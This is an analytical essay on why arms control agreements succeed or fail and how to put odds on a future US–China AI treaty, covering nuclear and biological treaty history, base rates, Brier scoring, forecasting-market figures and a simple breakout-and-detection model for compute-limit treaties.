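In 1993 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution calling for a treaty to stop the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Governments assigned the negotiations to the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. They agreed on a negotiating mandate in 1995 but, more than 30 years later, have not negotiated a text. Pakistan has been the open objector for most of the time since 2009, saying a halt would lock in India's larger supply of material.

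The American position on a fissile material cutoff treaty shows why claims that something cannot be verified deserve caution. In 2004 the George W. Bush administration announced that effective verification was not realistic, arguing that inspections would be very intrusive and expensive and would still leave doubts. Five years later Barack Obama called for a verified treaty, although verification technology had changed little. The Bush administration had made its claim sound technical, but it was judging whether verification was worth the expense and intrusion.

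The other missing agreement is a protocol for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated. Negotiators worked on the protocol from 1995 and had a draft of about 200 pages by the spring of 2001. On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected it. He said it would not catch cheats and would put defence secrets and commercial information at risk. The talks collapsed, and 25 years later there is still no protocol.

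Mahley's forecast that this approach would not work has therefore held, but his own government did more than anyone to bring that about. His objection had substance, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can also grow a weapon, and someone can destroy the evidence quickly. Chemical plants pose a similar problem, yet governments agreed in 1993 to inspect them. In September 2025 Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the biological convention with an AI verification system. He gave no details, but the US government no longer seems to regard the task as hopeless.

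### Agreements that governments lost

The INF Treaty proved Talbott and many other pessimists wrong, and it lasted 31 years. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, after accusing Russia of building a forbidden cruise missile and complaining that the treaty did not bind China. Anyone who said in 1987 that the missiles it banned were gone for good was also wrong.

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and let them inspect each other's bases. Drozdenko (2026) writes in *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* that the treaty had been in trouble since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, well before it expired, and that Moscow then tried to use it as leverage against American aid to Kyiv. In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to keep to the limits for another year, without verification. Trump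 told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me" but apparently never replied to the Kremlin, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Trump posted the same day that experts should work on "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). His administration wants China included in a new treaty.

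So far nothing binding has replaced it. The sequence of reports since February is short:

- In February, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two countries talked.
- In August, when those six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) found no dialogue under way.
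- On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).
- On 19 November, in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin jointly promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

The Shenzhen promise has no timetable, and the three leaders announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply. The declaration also repeats a 41-year-old line that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*). A joint declaration, two rungs lower on the ladder, has taken the place of a treaty with inspectors.

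Just before New START expired, Liang and Kimball (2026) wrote in *New START on the Brink* that no talks on a successor were in prospect, and that has remained true for the ten months since. Trump promised a better treaty but gave no date, so he has not broken that promise. The biggest difficulty is China, which has more than 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China therefore has little reason to accept a limit. Any formula that satisfies Beijing would have to let the other two keep more warheads than China or require them to make large cuts.

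### Do crises make agreement possible?

Jiang Tianjiao, an expert at Fudan University, thought further diplomatic progress on AI might need an accident or a crisis. Many people believe the same about arms control, mostly because of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for 13 days the two countries came close to war. Messages between the leaders took hours to arrive. Khrushchev used the radio to announce his final decision to withdraw the missiles, partly to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators had failed to agree on a test ban since 1958, but they finished this one in less than two weeks.

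The Cuban missile crisis surely helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree on a hotline. It had badly frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, who wrote to each other about a test ban soon afterwards. The hotline was an obvious solution to the slow communication they had just experienced, and it didn't require either side to give up any weapons.

But the crisis did not remove the obstacle to a full test ban, which was Moscow's refusal to accept as many inspections as Washington wanted. Fear made the leaders willing to sign a treaty, but without agreed inspections they had to leave out underground tests, which were hard to detect from abroad. Both countries went on to explode more bombs underground after the treaty than they had tested in total before it. Public alarm about radioactive fallout, which had been growing since the 1950s and was unrelated to Cuba, also pushed the leaders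 toward a treaty.

Other crises set agreements back:

- In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane two weeks before a summit in Paris where the leaders had planned to discuss a test ban. The summit collapsed.
- In December 1979 Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on the SALT II missile treaty, signed six months earlier, and it never ratified it.
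- In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Less than three months later, as the American missiles arrived, the Soviet negotiators left the INF talks.
- The war in Ukraine damaged New START and has outlasted it.

The Cuban missile crisis also made Soviet leaders resolve never to be so outgunned again, and they built missiles for the rest of the decade.

Zaidi and Dafoe's more limited version of the theory fits these cases better. They argue that a spectacular new technology and a sense of rupture in world politics can make radical proposals respectable. Both were present in 1946, and governments seriously discussed ideas that would have sounded mad in 1938, but they still did not reach an agreement.

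Agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis and deadlock followed the other four cases, perhaps because in 1962 both leaders came to fear the same thing, a war that neither wanted and that their own subordinates might start. In the other cases, each government mainly blamed the other. If so, an AI accident that frightened Washington and Beijing equally could help, while one that looked like an attack would probably do harm. But the theory rests on one success, and the history up to 1962 gave little reason to expect that success.

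### What separates the successes from the failures

These cases are few and were chosen after their outcomes were known, so a pattern found in them could easily fail to hold in a larger sample. The table lists the features that seem to matter most.

| Proposal | What the parties would give up | How others could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban | Tests above ground, but not underground | Mostly from outside the country | Signed 1963 |
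| INF Treaty | One class of missile, out of large arsenals | Satellites and inspectors | Signed 1987, ended 2019 |
| Landmine ban | A weapon many armies could replace | Mainly each government's own reports | Signed 1997 without the major military powers |
| Baruch Plan | The bomb and control of all dangerous nuclear work | Inspectors throughout each country | Failed 1946 |
| End to producing fissile material | Future bomb material | Inspectors at sensitive plants | Not negotiated |
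| Biological inspection protocol | Secrecy of laboratories and companies | Visits to sites with legitimate uses | Rejected 2001 |

The agreements that governments reached were narrow and left each country's main means of defence in place. After the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union could still destroy each other many times over. The Baruch Plan, by contrast, would have taken away the weapon that American officials relied on to defend Europe and that Stalin most wanted.

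An agreement can demand more of some countries than of others, however. The United States would give up almost nothing by agreeing to stop making bomb material, because it has plenty and stopped production decades ago. Pakistan would give up a good deal, and under a consensus rule it can block the agreement. The landmine campaigners solved this problem by leaving the reluctant countries out. That wouldn't work for New START's successor or a limit on the most advanced AI, because the reluctant countries are the ones whose weapons or AI systems cause the worry.

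Narrow scope isn't a reliable sign of success either. Nitze's 1982 compromise failed, although it asked less of Moscow than the zero option, which succeeded. Abolishing a whole class of missile was easier to check, because any missile an inspector found was a violation.

Verification mattered in every case except landmines, but it rarely set a fixed limit on what could be agreed. Negotiators excluded tests they couldn't detect, waited for satellites, or accepted inspections once a leader was willing. The biological protocol is the likeliest case of a real technical barrier, but even there the American government has changed its mind about whether to attempt verification.

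Changes of leadership are the hardest factor to allow for, because they can either help or set back arms control. Gorbachev made two "impossible" concessions within three years of taking office. The Bush administration rejected the biological protocol about six months into its first term, after six years of negotiation, and Trump ended the INF Treaty. In early 1983, no forecaster could have known that Moscow would have two more leaders within a little over two years.

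A claim that a government will never accept something also applies to leaders who have not yet taken power. Trump's promise in Shenzhen that the United States "won't allow" global regulation of AI is good evidence about American policy while he is president, but his term ends in January 2029.

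## What odds should a forecaster give a new agreement?

A forecaster cannot judge from a few famous treaties whether the next agreement deserves odds of 2 per cent or 40. Professional forecasters usually start with a base rate and then adjust it. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team of Metaculus forecasters estimated the chance that China would fight over contested territory before 2028. The team began with China's past wars and border clashes, adjusted for recent events, and arrived at 27 per cent. The project's larger aim was to estimate whether confidence-building agreements between the United States and China would succeed, but its first forecasts covered only the dangers.

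A base rate for agreements is harder to find, because somebody has to decide what counts as an agreement and what counts as a missed chance to make one.

### How rare is arms control?

Countries spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Two rivals could often save money without either falling behind if both cut back. Yet agreements to do so are "exceedingly rare historically", according to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), which doesn't calculate a rate.

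In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman later put the number of arms control agreements since 1713 at about 225, slightly more than the number of wars between states. That is roughly 0.7 a year worldwide. The definition is broad enough to include the Treaty of Versailles, which the winners of the First World War imposed on Germany, so there have been fewer bargains between equals. But most of the agreements date from the second half of the twentieth century, so the recent rate is higher than the average.

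To estimate the odds for one pair of rivals, a forecaster also needs to know how many pairs could have made an agreement each year. Each pair had about a 1.4 per cent chance if there were 50 pairs in a typical year, or 3.6 per cent if there were only 20. Both 50 and 20 are guesses, and treaties with many members complicate the calculation.

### Why inspection gets in the way

Coe and Vaynman think fear of cheating only partly explains the rarity, because a government that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors go everywhere. But inspectors would also learn where and how to attack, as with the Baruch Plan. They call this the transparency–security trade-off and model it as a game between a state that might arm in secret and a rival that watches it.

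The watched state will keep a deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

The left side is what the state can expect to lose by cheating. S is the value the deal saves for the two sides together, λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and δ is the weight the state puts on the future. The right side is the temptation to cheat. W is the state's position once newly armed, V is its position after being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the effort.

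Fast, decisive cheating requires much closer monitoring. Suppose, with made-up values, that δ is 0.9, S is 2, W − V is 6 and k is 0.1. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success per period, the rival needs at least a 16 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent and nothing else changes, the rival needs at least a 43 per cent chance of detecting it.

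When spies and satellites can detect cheating reliably enough, the parties need no inspectors. Otherwise the watched state has to open up until τ reaches the minimum. But openness also improves the rival's prospects in a war or an arms race, and if τ exceeds some maximum, the rival would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. In the model, if inspection revealed nothing of military value except whether the state was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

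Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the most striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet kept obstructing inspectors. The worst disputes concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his refusals as proof that he was hiding weapons.

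The same problem limited what the great powers could agree on between the world wars. They restricted battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but not aircraft or armies. Britain opposed inspections of aircraft and armies partly because inspectors would have seen how weak its defences were. According to Coe and Vaynman's appendix, the CIA noted in a 1951 estimate that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things but would also expose more American secrets.

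These three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries, so the trade-off clearly matters in important cases. But Coe and Vaynman chose the settings for variety rather than at random, so they can't say what share of all failed negotiations the trade-off explains.

Above all, a forecaster should ask whether an agreement needs monitoring. Two governments can hold talks or issue parallel statements without opening their military bases to inspectors, so the rarity of arms control is weak evidence against less demanding agreements like these.

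Other conditions matter besides monitoring. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) says arms control is more likely to succeed when there are clear lines between what is allowed and what is not. In a 2022 survey of past attempts to restrict weapons, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth grouped such conditions under desirability and feasibility. Desirability weighs a weapon's military value against how horrible people find it, while feasibility covers the political and social factors that help or hinder a restriction.

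*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* also lists successes, including restrictions on chemical and biological weapons, landmines, blinding lasers, exploding bullets and weapons of mass destruction in space. A forecaster cannot calculate odds from this list because it leaves out the failures.

### The odds depend on the comparison

A forecaster could reasonably put the chance of "an agreement on AI" in the coming year at 1 per cent or 50, depending on which past cases they treat as similar. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements over some 50 years. For all other weapons since the Second World War, it finds only two major ones, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that has since collapsed. By contrast, the United States and China both endorsed three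 of the ten AI declarations compared earlier, in less than four years.

The table turns these counts into rough odds. If an average of r agreements are reached each year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−r).

| Past cases | Count | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control agreements by a given pair of rivals | About 225 since 1713, assuming 50 pairs | 1.4% |
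| Major verified agreements on non-nuclear weapons, worldwide | 2 since 1945 | 2.5% |
| Verified nuclear agreements, worldwide | More than 12 in about 50 years | 21% or more |
| AI declarations endorsed by both the United States and China | 3 in under 4 years | 55% |

The worldwide figures are too high for any particular treaty, because they count agreements between any countries on any subject. The figure for nuclear weapons also comes largely from governments that already had inspection methods and were used to negotiating. For a first verified treaty on a new technology, the record on non-nuclear weapons is probably a better guide.

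Counting every year for every pair of rivals has the opposite problem, since it includes decades when nobody tried to negotiate. Counting only serious negotiations is easy to abuse, because talks that produced a treaty always look serious afterwards. A better approach is to start from proposals. In *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, Kreps compiled a dataset of all arms control agreements proposed since 1945, with the dates any were signed and took effect. Such a list includes the failures, and a forecaster can use it to calculate separately how often governments sign proposed agreements and how often signed agreements enter into force.

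An agreement's design also affects its odds. Kreps (2018) describes a dilemma in nuclear diplomacy, where governments want strong legal obligations because they fear cheating, but also risk being tied down by them. A forecaster should therefore not apply the success rate of loose texts to strict ones. South China Morning Post's *AI deal shows China and US can work together* (2023) reported that one of the loose texts, the Bletchley Declaration, gave analysts high hopes.

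Borderline cases can also change the count. The Lima statement would count as a shared position, but according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, it would not count as a formal agreement.

Some studies can help a forecaster judge whether a treaty will work, but not how likely governments are to sign one. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* examines 22 cases since the First World War to find the conditions under which agreements succeeded or failed, but it leaves out cases in which governments never reached an agreement.

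### How often does the "impossible" happen?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying political forecasts in the 1980s and continued the project for almost 20 years. He told The Pennsylvania Gazette that when he started, people were asking whether there would be another arms control treaty. In the basic method, as Collins describes it in *Expert Political judgment*, experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and Tetlock later checked which one had happened.

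Tetlock's 2005 book is usually quoted as finding that about 15 per cent of the outcomes experts considered impossible or nearly so happened anyway. If that rate applied to diplomacy, about one in seven agreements that experts put in that category would happen.

Tetlock's 15 per cent figure probably doesn't apply directly to a new treaty. Each of his questions had three fairly ordinary outcomes, so even someone choosing at random would have been right a third of the time. A new treaty departs from the status quo, and in most years it doesn't happen. An expert with ten points to divide may also have given zero to an outcome that deserved 4 per cent, because zero was the nearest whole number. The finding is good evidence that experts use "impossible" too freely, but it gives little support for putting a treaty's chances at 15 per cent.

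Experts can also expect too much change. Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* found that experts gave harmful events a probability of about 45 per cent on average, but only 22 per cent of the events occurred. In October 2024, the average forecast was 44 per cent and 11 per cent occurred.

Moving the forecast closer to the base rate corrects both kinds of error. It raises the odds given by someone who calls an agreement impossible, and usually lowers those given by someone excited by a coming summit.

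### Scoring a probability

The standard way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For several forecasts, the score is the average:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

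Suppose a sceptic gives each of ten agreements a 2 per cent chance, and two of them happen. If forecasts are scored by squared error, where lower is better, the sceptic scores 0.02² = 0.0004 on each of the eight that do not happen and 0.98² = 0.9604 on each of the two that do, for an average of 0.192. A forecaster who gave each agreement 20 per cent would score 0.04 eight times and 0.64 twice, for a better average of 0.16, without having identified which two would succeed.

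If only one of the ten agreements happens, the sceptic does slightly better, scoring 0.096 to the other forecaster's 0.10. The sceptic does better whenever fewer than 11 per cent of the agreements succeed, because 11 is halfway between the two forecasts. A sceptic can therefore have a good record despite a few embarrassing misses, provided they made many forecasts and most were right.

Wrong forecasts also receive a smaller penalty if they were cautious. Jiang Tianjiao, for example, had called concrete bilateral steps on AI "unlikely" before the two governments agreed on an incident channel. If "unlikely" meant 25 per cent, his penalty would be 0.56, whereas a forecast of 2 per cent would have received 0.96.

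The Brier score hardly distinguishes between forecasts of 2 per cent and zero. If the agreement is reached, the penalty is 0.96 for the first and 1 for the second. Yet the forecasts imply very different bets. Someone who says 2 per cent should be willing to bet on the agreement at 50 to 1, while someone who believes the chance is zero should be willing to bet against it at any odds.

### What forecasters have said about AI treaties

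Metaculus has asked its users about two similar events. In *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, users forecast whether both countries will have joined a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". In *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, they forecast only whether the two countries will have signed one. Later figures come from a July 2025 copy of the first question and from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, which covers both questions in August 2025.

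| Question and date of forecast | By 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party to a treaty, October 2024 | 1% | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Party to a treaty, July 2025 | Resolved No | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Party to a treaty, August 2025 | Resolved No | 16% | 25% | – |
| Signed a treaty, January 2025 | 1% | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Signed a treaty, August 2025 | – | 26% | 40% | 50% |

The first deadline has passed without a treaty, so the 1 per cent forecast from October 2024 has a Brier score of 0.0001. In Metaculus' *US TikTok ban or forced sale*, 11 people also estimated a 1 per cent chance of a US–China AI treaty if TikTok were banned or sold. No treaty followed, so their forecast has the same score.

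These scores are excellent, but two easy questions cannot show which forecaster understands diplomacy best. The October 2024 forecast had less than three months to run, and nobody was close to a treaty. A forecaster who said 5 per cent would have scored 0.0025, and one who called a treaty impossible would have scored a perfect zero. The forecasts for 2030 and later could show who has the better understanding.

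Those later forecasts also come from few people and have changed a lot. By January 2025, only 19 people had answered the question about signing. By August, the estimate for 2040 had fallen from 71 per cent to 50. Losing seven months of a 15-year horizon would explain a drop of only about two points, so most of the change must come from forecasters changing their minds or new ones joining.

The gap between the forecasts on the two questions is more informative. In August 2025, users gave a 26 per cent chance that both countries would sign a treaty by 2030 and a 16 per cent chance that both would be parties by then. Together, these forecasts imply that a treaty signed by both countries would have roughly a 60 per cent chance of taking effect for both by 2030. That seems reasonable given how slowly governments ratify treaties, and data like Kreps's could test it.

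In June 2026, Metaculus users gave a 9 per cent chance that the United States and China would agree before 2029 to limit frontier AI development. That is just under 4 per cent a year, close to the 4 per cent the first question implied up to 2030. Nearly two years of news, including the decision to restart official talks, seem to have changed the odds very little, although an "agreement" is a looser test than a treaty.

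Numbers from thinner markets deserve less weight. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium* stood at 23 per cent for a moratorium on the most advanced AI by the end of 2033, with very little trading. A ban by a coalition of some of the major powers would also count, so a Yes wouldn't necessarily mean that the United States and China had reached an agreement.

### How the time horizon changes the odds

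A small chance each year adds up. If an agreement has a constant chance p of happening each year, the chance that it happens within n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 5 per cent a year, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

| Chance each year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
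| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

Two people can give the same odds of an agreement next year, yet one may call an agreement very unlikely and the other quite possible because they have different deadlines in mind.

The same arithmetic lowers the odds as a deadline approaches. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* included one on whether at least three Middle Eastern or North African states, excluding four of the larger powers, would announce a new security agreement by 30 June 2026. With about five months left, the consensus was 5 per cent, down from 13 per cent about two months earlier. Time alone would have reduced it only to about 9 or 10 per cent, so the forecasters had presumably also seen no sign of a deal.

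Other forecasters seem to adjust less for the time remaining. In March 2025, five Metaculus users gave a 39 per cent chance that diplomatic engagement between the United States and China on nuclear risks would increase that year. In October, with less than three months to go, 100 forecasters still gave 35 per cent. If the question had depended on a single event with a constant monthly chance, the forecast should have fallen to about 13 per cent. The October group may have had new reasons for optimism, or it may have understood "increase" differently.

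The constant rate is a convenient assumption that can fail in several ways. For example, the forecaster may not know the true rate. Suppose there is an even chance that a permanent obstacle rules an agreement out, and that otherwise an agreement has a 10 per cent chance of being reached each year. The odds for the first year are still 5 per cent, but the odds over ten years are 33 per cent, compared with 40 per cent under the constant rate. After ten years without an agreement, the odds for the next year drop to 2.6 per cent, because the long wait is evidence of a permanent obstacle.

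The October 2024 Metaculus forecasts imply an annual chance of agreement that falls over time. It is about 4.2 per cent up to 2030, 2.6 per cent over the next five years, and 2.1 per cent from 2035 to 2040. Users may have reasoned that if the two countries can agree at all, they will probably do so fairly soon.

Politics also makes agreements much more likely in some years than in others. Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, *Enemies in Agreement*, used data from 1816 to 2007 and found that agreements were more likely when a country had a change of leadership or public unrest. The later book attributes this to uncertainty. Rivals who are sure the other side would cheat don't negotiate, but a new leader gives them some reason to doubt it, which makes a deal with strong monitoring worth the risk. Countries that already cooperate informally may respond to the same uncertainty by writing their arrangements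 down. The effect is only an average, but it is a reason not to assume the odds under Trump will hold after his term.

Technology can also change the rate. Coe and Vaynman suspect that electronic communications and overhead photography helped make agreements more common in the twentieth century.

All this makes distant forecasts less reliable, as well as changing the odds. *Long range subjective probability* reports that many scholars expect predictability to decline over time as small disturbances compound, and that some consider long-range forecasting impossible. A forecaster who gives 40 per cent for 2036 should be less confident in that number than in a forecast for next spring.

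### Turning "impossible" into a number

One example is a claim made to an automated forecasting system in April 2026. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) concerns whether the two governments' official dialogue will commit them to a shared technical test for AI safety by the end of 2027. The page displayed a 25 per cent chance, but this was not a market price because nobody had traded. The system's written estimate was 7 per cent. The steps below take the claim a sceptic might make, that Washington and Beijing will never agree on such a test, and turn it into a forecast as of early December 2026.

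1. **Fix the claim.** Write down the parties, the rung, the deadline and the evidence that would settle it. Here the governments must name a specific set of tests or protocols. Recognising each other's separate standards isn't enough, but near-identical statements published within a day of each other count as a joint one. Such details matter, because a vague promise to "work toward safety" would be far more likely.

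2. **Look for a hard constraint.** Nothing in logic or physics stops two governments from publishing the same test. Distrust and rivalry are soft constraints, so the answer can be low but not zero.

3. **Find at least two groups of similar cases.** The two governments have often endorsed general declarations, which gives a chance of about 55 per cent a year. Verified treaties on non-nuclear weapons give about 2.5 per cent. A shared test is more specific than a declaration but needs no inspectors, so the forecast should fall between the two, and probably nearer the bottom, since the two countries have never agreed on a technical standard of this kind.

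4. **Adjust for the time available.** There are about 13 months left, so the yearly rates need little change. With a deadline of 2035 they would need a great deal.

5. **Adjust for the particular case, without counting anything twice.** Scott Bessent expects the two sides to exchange testing practices, which helps. Their trade truce expires in January, which could hurt. Rivalry alone is a weak reason to go lower. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control*, the researcher Tobias Risse found that rivalry with another major power raises both the costs and the benefits of arms control for a major power, and doesn't much change its support.

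6. **Split the event into stages and multiply.** Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the dialogue keeps meeting, a 20 per cent chance that it then settles on one common test, and a 50 per cent chance that both governments publish the details in time. The result is 8 per cent. The last stage is easy to forget. One of the forecasters in Wehsener and colleagues' project gave a 60 per cent chance that the United States would build neural networks into its nuclear command systems by 2028, but only a 35 per cent chance that the public would find out, which makes 21 per cent for a confirmed case.

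7. **Compare the answers, then write down one number and a date for reviewing it.** The stages give 8 per cent, which is within the range from step 3 and close to the system's 7 per cent. If the sceptic would refuse to bet at those odds, one of the stages needs another look. The number should also change as time passes. If the odds are 8 per cent in December 2026 and no draft has appeared by the end of September 2027, the calendar alone brings them down to about 2 per cent.

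## Is a verified limit on advanced AI impossible?

A treaty that limits how powerful AI systems may become, and lets the parties check on one another, is on the top rung of the ladder. Washington and Beijing have not tried to negotiate one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case against such a treaty in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, where he called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful".

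### Why Aschenbrenner expects a treaty to fail

His argument is only a paragraph long, and it rests on four premises:

1. A government will accept strict limits on AI only if it believes that AI is about to become extremely powerful, because otherwise the danger won't seem real.
2. A government that believes this will also see the prize. The leader could dominate the world economically and militarily, and a country a few months behind might stay behind for good.
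3. Breakout, which means leaving or cheating on an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond, would be easy.
4. Each government knows that its rivals face the same temptation, so even one that would rather comply has a reason to cheat first.

He concludes that any limit would be extremely unstable, and that the odds of a good enough treaty are slim.

Aschenbrenner limited his claim to a tight race and the early phase around superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), so it should not be scored as if it ruled out every AI treaty. In a note, he contrasted this situation with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so that neither could overwhelm the other by secretly building more. He also thought China might accept a deal once the United States was clearly going to win.

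He added a jab about how badly climate treaties have gone. The comparison is weak because governments did sign those treaties, so it gives more reason to doubt that they would comply with an AI treaty than that they would sign one.

### What Clare said in reply

The researcher Stephen Clare answered on the Effective Altruism Forum that Aschenbrenner had seriously underargued the point, giving it about 140 words in a 160-page document. Clare thought breakout might be hard because governments could use controls built into chips, oversight of cloud computing, inspections, and methods not yet invented. He also thought the incentives might differ from those in the second premise. Leaders might decide that an all-out race was too dangerous to be worth winning, or accept a share of the benefits and decision-making instead. Cooperation also need not be all or nothing, since the United States and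 the Soviet Union agreed on missile defences and non-proliferation during the Cold War.

The last point is true but does little to weaken Aschenbrenner's claim, which was about a treaty strong enough to hold back superintelligence. Narrow agreements on misuse or accidents could all succeed without contradicting his claim.

The incentives Clare describes also depend on whether governments think anyone can control superintelligence. Aschenbrenner treats belief in powerful AI as one belief, but a government could believe either that superintelligence would give its owner enormous power or that nobody could own it because nobody could control it. Another forum user drew this distinction and concluded that a treaty would have very good prospects if both governments thought control was impossible, while Aschenbrenner's position would get stronger if control turned out to be possible.

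The point about detection is a technical claim, and it needs a standard. How quickly would inspectors have to catch a cheat?

### A simple model of breakout

Let D be the number of months between the start of cheating and its detection, R the months the other parties then need to answer it effectively, and L the months the cheater needs to gain a decisive lead. The answer might be sanctions, sabotage or a restart of the other parties' own programmes. A limit is stable only if

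D + R < L.

The table shows the margin, L − D − R, in months. All the numbers are made up for illustration, and R is 3 throughout.

| Time to detect cheating | Decisive lead in 3 months | In 9 months | In 24 months | In 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | −2 | +4 | +19 | +55 |
| 6 months | −6 | 0 | +15 | +51 |
| 12 months | −12 | −6 | +9 | +45 |
| 24 months | −24 | −18 | −3 | +33 |

If a cheater needs only three months to break out, the treaty fails in every row, even if inspectors notice on the first day. With a five-year breakout, slow and clumsy inspection is good enough. Detection changes the outcome only in the middle columns, so people who argue about satellites and whistleblowers may actually disagree about how long a breakout takes.

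Aschenbrenner puts breakout time in months, but it depends partly on what the treaty requires. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concede that leaving AI chips in place could make breakout quick. If the parties scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more. The draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and relies on inspectors to compensate for the shorter breakout time. Negotiators could lengthen that time by scrapping the chips and factories, but fewer governments would sign.

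Detection is also a matter of chance. Suppose inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of catching a cheat in any month. If a cheat needs nine months to gain a decisive lead and a response takes three, inspectors have six months to catch the cheat, and a 47 per cent chance of doing so. Doubling the monthly chance to 20 per cent raises this to 74 per cent. Keeping the monthly chance at 10 per cent but extending the time needed for a decisive lead to 24 months raises it to 89 per cent.

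Whether those odds would deter a government from cheating depends on what it hopes to gain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it values winning the race at 10, the loss from an AI it can't control at 50, and the penalty for being caught at 3. If it is 95 per cent sure of keeping control, undetected cheating is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7, and deterring it takes a 70 per cent chance of being caught. If it is 85 per cent sure, undetected cheating is worth 1, and a 25 per cent chance is enough. Below about 83 per cent, it wouldn't cheat even if there were no inspectors. A modest drop in leaders' confidence that they can control the AI can therefore do as much to deter cheating as a large improvement in surveillance.

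This calculation overstates the treaty's appeal in one respect, because it assumes that the rival complies. A government that suspects its rival of building the system anyway avoids no danger by holding back, since an uncontrolled superintelligence built abroad would threaten it too. That is Aschenbrenner's fourth premise and the strongest part of his case. Inspections would therefore have to assure compliant governments that their rivals are also complying, as well as deter cheating.

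### What the treaty drafts would limit

Treaty drafts usually limit the computing used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning AI systems above an agreed level. Later drafts are much more detailed, but they set the limit at different levels. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for limiting AI or checking such limits, four of which include specific thresholds. The strictest would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and the loosest above 10²⁷, a thousand times more.

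MIRI's draft is the strictest proposal. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and larger runs would be banned. The ban would cover a repeat of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. A council led by the United States and China would run the system. Penalties would start with sanctions and could escalate to disrupting a rogue project.

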